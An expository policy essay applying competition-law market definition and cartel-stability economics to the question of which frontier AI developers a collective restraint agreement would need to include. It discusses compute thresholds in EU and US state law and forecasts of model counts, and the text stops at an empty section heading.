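# Defining the Frontier AI Market for Self-Regulation

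## What it means to define a market for self-regulation

Self-regulation means that companies in an industry write and enforce rules for their own conduct without waiting for a government to do it. In artificial intelligence, the companies that matter most for self-regulation are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the most advanced level. Each can bind itself alone, but a company that slows down by itself may fall behind its rivals. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, noted that competitive pressure might lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. This is why there is interest in collective restraint, an agreement by several developers to hold back from something each would otherwise do, such as a very large training run or a risky release. The companies covered by the agreement are its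 members, and an outsider is a company that is not covered but could do what the agreement restricts.

Anyone drafting a self-regulation agreement has to decide whom to invite. In mid-2026 the answer could have been two companies, six, a dozen, or anyone with enough chips to run a downloaded model. People define "the frontier" differently, so better data would not settle the question. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Sexton's criterion, that a model represent the state of the art, does not explain why the list has seven models rather than five or nine.

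The rival counts rest on several technical terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Large models take upwards of 10^25 of them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions for testing models, and a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines many benchmark results into one score. The lag is the time between one group of models reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists it among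 the methods that yield smaller models with much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

Competition lawyers have argued over a similar problem for decades. When two canoe makers want to merge, an agency has to know whether they compete only with other canoe makers or also with makers of kayaks and rowing boats. The merger may create a near-monopoly in the narrower group but may hardly matter in the wider one. Lawyers call the right grouping the relevant market, meaning the products and firms, within some geographic area, that compete closely enough for a court or agency to judge them together. Nobody can calculate market shares until the market is defined, or measures of concentration such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms.

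### The hypothetical monopolist test

Agencies can define a market by looking at how the industry classifies its products, whether prices and customers are distinct, and whether there is direct evidence that two firms compete for the same buyers. The most systematic method is the hypothetical monopolist test, set out in the US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 merger guidelines. In this test, the analyst supposes that one profit-seeking firm is the only present and future seller of a candidate group of products, while the terms of everything outside the group stay fixed. If that firm would impose a small but significant and lasting price rise, often 5 percent, on at least one product in the group, the group is wide enough to be a market, because too few buyers have good enough alternatives outside it. If it would not, the group is too narrow, and the analyst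 adds products and repeats the test, as *The Logic of Market Definition* (Glasner and Sullivan, 2020) describes.

In a hypothetical example, three companies sell an AI coding assistant for $100 a month. Each customer costs $60 a month to serve, and the companies have 1,000 customers between them, so their joint profit is $40,000 a month. If a single owner controlled all three and raised the price to $105, it would earn $45 on each customer who stayed. Its profit would be unchanged if about 111 customers left, a number economists call the critical loss. As a fraction of sales, the critical loss equals r/(r + m), where r is the price rise and m is the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. In this example, that is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11.1 percent.

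Now suppose that 200 customers would in fact leave. Profit drops to 800 × $45 = $36,000, the rise does not pay, and the three companies are not a market. Most of the 200, it turns out, would go to a fourth company that has 500 customers on the same terms. So the analyst puts the fourth company into the group. A sole owner of all four who raised every price might lose only 100 customers out of 1,500, and would then earn 1,400 × $45 = $63,000 where the old profit was $60,000. The four companies form a market. (The break-even sum is a shortcut. Strictly speaking the test asks what a profit-maximising owner would do, and the Department of Justice concedes that the two analyses differ somewhat.)

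The 5 percent is a convention, and Glasner and Sullivan argue that the test should instead reflect the harm the analyst fears. If a plentiful substitute becomes attractive once prices rise by 3 percent, a merger could raise prices by at most 3 percent, and a test at 5 percent includes suppliers who would do nothing to prevent that smaller rise. If the analyst fears a large increase at a bidding round three years away, the test should use a large increase and a long horizon, and the resulting market may well include different firms. In practice, the same companies can be placed in different markets. Eben (2021), in *The Antitrust Market Does Not Exist*, gives the example of General Electric's jet engines. When the European Commission examined a joint venture between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, it considered only the competition among engine makers to have their engines certified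 for an aircraft. When it examined General Electric's bid for Honeywell, it also considered the later competition between engines that were already certified. Eben sees nothing improper in this, because a market is a tool for answering a particular question and a different question may need a different market.

### From prices to restraint

The market that the hypothetical monopolist test identifies for pricing may not be the right one for a collective restraint. The two cases are formally alike, since some versions of the test replace the monopolist with a hypothetical cartel, a group of sellers who act as one, and developers who jointly hold back are doing the same thing with something other than price. But under the US guidelines, market definition considers only whether customers would switch, and the responses of other suppliers enter at other stages of the analysis. The success of a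 restraint depends on those responses. If several developers agree not to train models above a certain size, it matters little where their subscribers go, but the agreement fails if someone else trains such a model.

The two questions can pick out different firms. A small company that adapts a modest model for law offices may take customers from the largest developers, and so belong in the same market. But it has no prospect of a frontier training run, so its signature would add nothing to a pledge against such runs. A laboratory with plenty of chips and no customers competes in no market, yet it could undermine the pledge. Vipra and Korinek separated the market for cutting-edge models, which they expected to tend toward natural monopoly (one supplier serving everyone more cheaply than several could), from a far more competitive market behind the frontier that included many open-source models.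 That division suits a study of market power. But if a restraint concerns a dangerous use that models behind the frontier already support, limiting it to the cutting-edge market would leave out most of the relevant actors.

The test should therefore be to find the smallest group of developers whose joint restraint others would not soon undo. Glasner and Sullivan quote a similar test from Lawrence Sullivan's 1977 antitrust handbook. Under that test, a market exists if, when its sellers raise prices or cut output, supply from elsewhere would not arrive fast enough or in large enough quantities to restore the old price or output. The two tests are nearly the same if the restrained activity replaces output.

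The procedure is much like the original. An analyst names the act that the members would give up and for how long, then starts with the developers best placed to do it and supposes that they all stop. The analyst then asks whether any outsider could and would do the same thing within that period, on a scale that defeats the purpose of stopping. If so, the analyst adds that outsider to the group and asks again.

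Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies A and B could begin a training run of the forbidden size today, C in four months, D in ten and E in thirty, and that each would do so if free to. The relevant group is A and B for a three-month pause, A through D for a one-year pause, and all five for a three-year pause. The companies are the same in each case, so the number of frontier developers can't be determined until someone specifies what they are to refrain from and for how long.

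One complication is the choice of baseline. In the 1956 Cellophane case, the US Supreme Court in effect asked whether DuPont could profitably raise the price of cellophane from its existing level. But a monopolist will already have raised its price until any further increase would be unprofitable, so this test makes even a monopolist look constrained. An analyst of self-regulation can make a similar mistake by looking only at what companies outside the agreement do now. A company may have no large training run under way because it cannot hope to catch the leaders, but it may start one as soon as the leaders stop.

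Dependence among developers has the opposite effect. If C keeps up mainly by distilling the models of A and B, a halt by A and B also slows C, so the group can be smaller than C's present capability would suggest. It would be rash to assume this of every follower without evidence.

Finally, the procedure may never reach a stopping point. If the act to be restrained is running a model whose weights are already on thousands of machines, each round reveals another outsider, and no agreement among developers can achieve that restraint. Even when the procedure does stop, it shows only that outsiders would not undo the agreement. Members may still cheat, and larger groups are generally harder to hold together, which is why the test asks for the smallest group. The test also does not establish that competition law permits rivals to agree.

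### Kaplow's objection

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, the most radical critic of market definition, wants competition law to abandon it. His central argument, in *Why (Ever) Define Markets?* (Kaplow 2010), concerns the choice between two imperfect markets, one too narrow and the other too broad. The better choice is presumably the one that gives the smaller error in estimating a firm's market power, its ability to raise prices profitably. But measuring either error requires a best estimate of that power, and anyone who has that estimate no longer needs to define a market.

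Worse, defining a market discards information. Suppose a merger should be blocked if it would raise prices by 5 percent or more, and the best estimate from all the evidence is 6 percent. Market shares suggest an increase of 10 percent if the market is defined narrowly and 4 percent if it is defined broadly. The broad market gives the figure closer to the best estimate, so the analyst adopts it and allows a merger that should have been blocked based on that estimate. Market definition, in Kaplow's words, "assumes the conclusion that it is designed to help reach". He thinks the hypothetical monopolist test is no better, since it shows what an imaginary monopolist could charge, when the issue is what the actual parties could charge.

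Defining the frontier for a one-year pause as companies A, B, C and D requires first judging that D would have undermined a pause by the other three, and that E will not undermine a pause by all four. The claim that "the frontier is able to restrain itself" then follows from the definition. The people choosing the definition also have interests. A company that wants no pause can include everyone with a rack of chips, so that agreement looks hopeless, while one that wants a quick announcement can include only itself and a friendly rival.

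However, the objection is weaker in one respect for self-regulation than for antitrust analysis. Kaplow objects to inferring shares from a market and power from those shares. Someone drafting a restraint does not need shares, only a list of firms to invite. Glasner and Sullivan make a related point in defence of ordinary market definition, arguing that it is hard to assess the danger of coordination among sellers without some idea of which firms would have to cooperate for it to work. Kaplow had by then dismissed an earlier round of critics in *Market Definition Alchemy*. His case against inferring power from shares may be sound, but it does not show that the list is unnecessary.

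Eben offers a useful reply to the remaining problem, the circularity in how the list comes about. Eben grants that no market is there to be discovered, but asks for what philosophers of science call process objectivity. This means that the result may change if the question changes, but should not change if a different person does the work. The analyst must therefore state the purpose, the perspective and the selection criteria before drawing any boundary. But Eben also quotes the competition lawyer Robertson, who warns that observers may suspect a policy motive where the law itself gives no reason for markets to differ from case to case.

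Robertson's suspicion is fair, since a person can choose the purpose with an answer already in mind. Fixing the purpose in advance limits this problem. Once the act, the period and the amount of outside activity that would count as failure are written down, an opponent who thinks E belongs in the group has to argue from evidence about E's chips, staff and intentions. Changing the definition to include or exclude E would mean publicly changing the stated purpose.

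### Four candidate definitions

The test requires judging who could and would do the restrained activity. Nobody can observe this directly, so any workable rule has to use a measurable proxy. A definition by computing power includes every company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers can estimate training compute before a training run begins. A definition by benchmark capability includes every company whose best model scores within a set distance of the leader on a capability index. A definition by users includes every company whose models reach more than a set number of people or earn more than a set share of revenue. A definition by open availability includes every company that releases capable models whose weights are free to download, as well as everyone with the hardware to run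 them.

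## How many firms can hold a joint restraint

A group large enough to keep outsiders from undoing a restraint may be too large to hold together. Each member gives something up, and might do better by carrying on while the others hold back. Economists have studied this problem mainly in cartels, and their simplest model gives a threshold to compare with any count of frontier developers.

Suppose that n equal firms agree to hold back. Their restraint yields a gain of 1 in each period, for instance money that they no longer spend on outbidding one another for chips and staff, and they split it equally. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole gain for one period. The others then stop holding back as well, and nobody gains anything afterwards. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on the next period relative to the present one. Keeping the agreement is worth

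1/n + d/n + d²/n + … = (1/n) / (1 − d),

while breaking it is worth 1. Keeping it pays at least as well as breaking it when

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms therefore need a weight of 0.50, four need 0.75, six need 0.83 and twelve need 0.92. Under the same condition, a weight of d can support an agreement among at most 1/(1 − d) firms, so firms with a weight of 0.95 could hold an agreement among twenty.

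The value of d depends on a firm's patience and on the length of a period, which is the time the other members take to notice a breach and respond to it. If a firm values a gain one year away at 0.8 of the same gain today, and the others take a year to notice and respond, at most five firms can hold the restraint. If the others take three months, d is the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.946, and the limit rises to eighteen.

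### Outsiders and lasting leads

Outsiders lower the weight further. If they undo the restraint with probability p in each period, a member can count on the next period's gain only with probability 1 − p, and the condition becomes d(1 − p) ≥ 1 − 1/n. Four firms need a weight of at least 0.75, so with d = 0.95 they would keep the agreement if there were no outsiders. With a 25 percent chance of outside disruption each period, the effective weight falls to 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, which is too low. The agreement fails because its members expect outsiders to disrupt it, possibly before any outsider has acted.

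| Members | Weight needed | Highest p the group can bear if d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 12% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 3.5% |

Judging whether a group has too many or too few firms requires some estimate of p. Shrinking the group from four to three lowers the required weight to 0.67, but the firm that leaves becomes an outsider, and p will probably rise. Adding firms can work better. If the four admit the two likeliest spoilers and p falls to 5 percent, the effective weight is 0.90, above the 0.83 that six firms need. Admitting another six minor companies that pose no threat would leave p unchanged but raise the requirement to 0.92, and the agreement would fail again.

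The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that a breaker gets nothing afterwards. A developer that trains the forbidden model may keep customers, researchers or a technical lead for years. If it keeps a fraction v of the gain in every later period, the condition becomes d(1 − v) ≥ 1 − 1/n, so a lasting lead undermines the restraint just as outsiders do. Once v reaches 1/n, no weight d below 1 is enough to sustain the restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises the related concern that very rapid AI progress may make development resemble a game that companies play only once, which weakens their reasons to cooperate.

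### Few and many, in theory and in the laboratory

The analysis so far assumes that every firm has joined. Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) studies whether firms would join at all, and finds that four firms are few enough for all to join, while six are too many. In the model, identical firms sell the same good, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Each firm first decides whether to take part in cartel bargaining, without knowing what the others will decide. The participants may then agree on output quotas before all firms choose how much to produce. Quotas are binding, so members can't cheat, and a firm can exploit the others only by staying out of the bargaining.

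The dividing line comes from comparing what a firm earns by joining with what it earns by staying out. With units scaled so that the profit on each item equals 1 minus total output, all n firms together produce 1/2, make a joint profit of 1/4 and receive 1/(4n) each. If one firm stays out, the rest still produce 1/2. The outsider's best output is then 1/4, which lowers the profit per item to 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/16. With four firms, an insider also earns 1/16, so staying out gains nothing, but with five an insider earns 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out.

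Selten calculated that an effective cartel is certain to form among two, three or four firms, but has about a 22 percent chance of forming among five and about a 1 percent chance among six. Most of the cartels that form among five firms leave one firm outside, and that firm earns twice as much as each member.

Selten did not expect the line to fall at five in every industry, since it depends on costs and demand. The collapse also depends on treating the firms alike. Agreements that a few firms stay out of are stable in the same model. With five firms, such an agreement pays the four insiders slightly more than Selten's solution does, and the outsider about twice as much. Selten excluded these partial agreements because identical firms have no way to settle which of them gets to stay out. Frontier developers are not identical, and a leading company may know that there will be no agreement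 unless it signs. A partial agreement among six or seven developers is therefore more plausible than one would expect from Selten's figure for six.

The limit is lower in laboratory experiments. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports a new series with two, three, four and five firms under a single design. In these Cournot experiments, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Collusion is indicated by total output below a benchmark, the level at which no firm could gain by changing its own quantity alone. Huck and colleagues found some collusion with two firms and output at about the benchmark with three. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above the benchmark.

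*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites later evidence of the same pattern, a 2018 study by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. That result comes from treatments without communication, and a replication of the difference between two and four firms used treatments without punishment. AI developers can talk, sign documents and hire auditors, so four is probably too strict a limit for a negotiated restraint. It is a better guide to tacit restraint, where companies watch each other but have no agreement. Collusion may also depend on time. When experimenters had groups of two and three play for 1,200 periods, the groups competed fiercely at first and slowly began to collude.

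### More competitors, more danger

The number of developers also affects what happens without a restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus s, wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

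Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), so if μ is below en, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, this probability is 50 percent with two teams, 75 percent with four, 83 percent with six and 92 percent with twelve.

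These figures match the weights in the repeated game, which is partly a coincidence of choosing μ = e. But both calculations depend on a firm's stake in what its own good behaviour protects. With n firms, that stake is only 1/n, so a firm loses less by behaving badly as the number of firms grows.

In this model, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a 3.0 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

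Gan (2026) presents a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan calculated how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard of catastrophe before a competing developer would accept the delay. The required reduction is 5.0 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are 53, 75 and 81 percent. The scenario is illustrative and the 75 percent figure is an assumption, so only the direction of change is informative. Even the direction depends on how the developers' hazards combine. If each developer adds a fixed hazard of its own, the pressure to race can ease beyond three developers, although total risk still rises across the cases Gan computed, from one developer to five.

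Gan concluded that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. Under a common rule, three developers would accept another month of delay for a 0.25 percent reduction in hazard, while each developer deciding alone would require 8.3 percent. However, the developers in this model choose one speed and keep it, so they cannot retaliate when another breaks the pledge, and the 1 − 1/n condition depends on retaliation. The result suggests that unmonitored pledges would fail, but it is little evidence about agreements whose members would notice a breach and react.

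### Unequal firms

The thresholds above assume equal firms, but frontier developers differ greatly in money, chips and talent. Suppose a member receives a share s of each period's gain and could seize an amount k by breaking the agreement. It will keep the agreement if d ≥ 1 − s/k. A company with a 5 percent share that could seize the entire gain needs a weight of at least 0.95, the same as a member of a group of twenty equal firms. If it could seize only 5 percent, it would have no reason to break the agreement.

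Suppose four firms could grab 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by leaving. If they split the gain equally, the strongest needs a weight of 0.75, just as in a group of four equals. If they split it in proportion to what each could grab, every firm needs only 0.50, as in a group of two equals. So an agreement among many firms need not be fragile, provided its terms favour those with the most to gain from leaving. Such terms may be hard to arrange. Members can't divide a lower risk of disaster among themselves, although they could vary how much each gives up. Smaller firms may also object to an agreement that lets the leader do more than they can.

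### Temptation and assurance

A deeper objection is that developers may not want to break the agreement. Suppose a company values joint restraint at 4, universal racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, the company does better by racing whatever the others do, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, the company prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so it needs assurance that they will. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

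In the assurance case, a company that believes the others will hold back with probability q expects 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so it holds back if q is at least 2/3. No value of q is enough in the temptation case. Askell and colleagues observed that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not vice versa. They added that repeated play can bring the temptation case closer to the assurance case, because a company that expects retaliation has less to gain from a breach.

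The number of companies matters less under assurance. Once everyone has joined, nobody gains by leaving, so a larger group doesn't need more patience, though each company does need more confidence in its rivals. If a single defector ruins the restraint and a company judges each rival separately, it must be 87 percent sure that each will comply when it has three rivals, and 96 percent sure when it has eleven. But companies can raise confidence in all their rivals at once by making the agreement take effect only when the last of them has signed. Under temptation, the same clause wouldn't help, because the companies that signed would still intend to cheat.

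It is uncertain which case applies to frontier AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race ahead of a slowly advancing level of safety, at the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable at intermediate levels. In one example from this middle range, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. The loss of about 1.5 percent from slowing down is enough to keep it racing, even though both firms would be better off if both held back. Because the model has only two firms, it can't show how the middle range changes as more join.

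Some facts fit the assurance case. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a company facing temptation would also like its rivals to slow down, and would lose nothing by making the same statement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) points out that companies also share an interest in avoiding an AI accident comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which would damage the whole industry's reputation. That shared interest makes joint restraint more valuable, but the temptation remains because the company that causes the accident bears only part of the damage.

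The number of firms that can hold a joint restraint may also depend on the restraint. Developers that all fear a particular release may need little more than assurance that the others will hold back too, whereas a cap on training runs gives a large advantage to whoever exceeds it. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder among close front-runners, because each has more to gain from a breach. A definition that admits only companies close to the leader will therefore tend to select a small group whose members are strongly tempted to break the restraint.

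### Three questions for each definition

Whether a joint restraint holds depends partly on how many companies the market definition includes. With up to about four members, theory and experiment give some grounds for optimism, at least if the companies can talk to each other. With more than six, the agreement requires very patient members, a shared preference for restraint, or terms that satisfy the strongest companies. The raw count overstates the difficulty if the additional companies could gain little by breaking away.

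The value of p is determined by how soon outsiders could undo the restraint, which depends on what the members agree not to do. For some restraints, the measured lag of open-weight models behind the leading models gives a rough idea of how long the members have before outsiders can undo the restraint.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that having few laboratories in the race to build artificial general intelligence makes partners identifiable and violations observable, but doesn't remove the cost of setting up and verifying each deal. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint at moderate levels of risk survives only if the hidden period is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

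Armstrong and colleagues found that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another's abilities, which seems to be the opposite result. But their teams have no agreement to enforce and use the information only to decide how recklessly to race. Members of a joint restraint need to know whether each of them is complying, and Askell and colleagues warned that vague terms may leave no clear line between compliance and breach. A vague membership rule can similarly obscure who is bound by the agreement. When a company starts a large training run, the others need to know whether a member has broken its word or an outsider has caught up, because retaliation might deter a member, but an outsider has promised nothing.

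## Counting by computing power

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models need special rules. Developers drafting a joint restraint could use the same measure. The rule is easy to state, but many leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating a training run

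An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and at 35 percent of full speed the same run would take fifteen weeks.

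An outsider who knows a model's parameter count and the amount of its training data can instead estimate the computation used to train it. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives the same figure.

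For many advanced models, the developer has disclosed neither set of facts, so Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the new model's score to read a compute value off each curve and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To check the method, Epoch left out the known models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

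An error of that size can move a company across a threshold. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred a total between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That range runs from just above the European legal threshold to the American one. In its wider database, Epoch calls an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

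Developers know their own totals, so the uncertainty mainly affects their rivals and the public. Developers that agreed to a restraint based on training compute would have to open their records to one another or to an auditor.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. As Maldonado explains, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can amend the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

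The American states use a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it, and California kept the number in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the statute covers models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. California reserves its strictest duties for developers that also exceed a revenue threshold.

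New York's RAISE Act originally added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and also covered distilled models. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois became the third state when Governor Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The three states now share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although only Illinois requires an independent audit.

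A threshold also needs a rule about which operations to count. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run. A recital to the EU Act also includes the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They argued in 2024 that later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent, and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. But a year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent for everything after pre-training, and many observers expected the share to rise.

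Observers disagree on whether any model has crossed 10^26. A Brookings explainer on the California law said that none had, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above current training runs. That distance can't be right, because Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is within a factor of five of the threshold. Epoch also puts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, and rates that estimate as high-precision.

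### From models to companies

Epoch lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei and Aramco. OpenAI developed eight of the models and Google six. Epoch believes another 22 models fall below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

Raising the threshold shrinks the group quickly. The table below places each company by its largest model with a numerical estimate.

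| Threshold (FLOP) | Companies | Companies lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 12 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia |
| 3 × 10^25 | 6 | ByteDance, Mistral |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 | Z.ai |
| 1 × 10^26 | 2 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are within about 10 percent of the European threshold, so a small change in accounting could reduce the number of companies above it from twelve to nine. Only xAI clearly exceeds 10^26. Anthropic qualifies through Claude Opus 4, but Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for that model is speculative, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Google and OpenAI may also qualify, because Epoch gives no figure for several of their models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

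The list ends in mid-2025, and the public evidence since then has barely changed the counts. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of findings still lists an xAI model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, above the European threshold but below the American one. Only one company is therefore still known to have reached 10^26, or two if Anthropic is included.

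Models from some prominent developers also fall below 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 each took an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek, which Sexton counted among the seven makers of frontier models, is therefore not on the list, while Aramco is. Z.ai is on the list only because of two older models, as GLM-4.7 would not qualify. Inflection qualifies through models from 2023 and 2024, although most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. A list based on past training runs can therefore include companies that no longer compete at the frontier and omit others that do.

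More companies have probably passed 10^26 in training runs they have not disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Individual runs may also have grown more slowly for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to another giant run.

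### How fast the count grows

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. The paper first projects the world's total AI compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year in the central case. It assigns 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about nine-tenths went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Finally, it draws models at random from each size range until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

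By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81), both 90 percent intervals. Even above 10^27, the median is 27 models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80.

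These forecasts deserve some caution. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted the model to data from those years. Their forecast of 12 to 38 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is a more demanding check. Public estimates include only three such models: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Either the forecast is too high or most of the large runs are secret, and the available data don't show which.

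A company may also have many models. The 33 models on Epoch's list average 2.75 per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 companies and 81 models from 29. The actual company counts should be lower, since the same developers keep releasing new models. Still, even half as many companies would be a large group for a voluntary agreement.

### A line that moves with the leader

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If the rule covers new models within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

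The count stays steady because of Kumar and Manning's assumptions. In the central version of their model, runs up to a tenth the size of the largest together account for a tenth of all training compute, runs up to half its size account for half, and so on. If the largest run takes a share L of the year's training compute, there are about ln(10)/L models within a factor of ten of it. Their central value for L is about 0.16, which gives 14.6 models. The formula doesn't depend on total compute, so the count stays the same however fast the industry grows.

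The formula gives 46 models with L at 0.05, the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range, and fewer than five with L at 0.5. They interpret L as a measure of how concentrated the largest-scale training is. A relative threshold therefore keeps the group small only as long as a few developers dominate.

On the public estimates, a tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the earlier table has five companies. But a single company can change the membership. If somebody trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the line would rise to 10^26 and could release OpenAI, Google and Meta from the agreement, unless one of them had made the run. Successfully restraining large runs would instead add members, because the line would stop rising and followers would cross it. At fivefold growth a year, a developer at 5 × 10^24 FLOP reaches 5 × 10^25 in about 17 months.

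### Measuring companies instead of training runs

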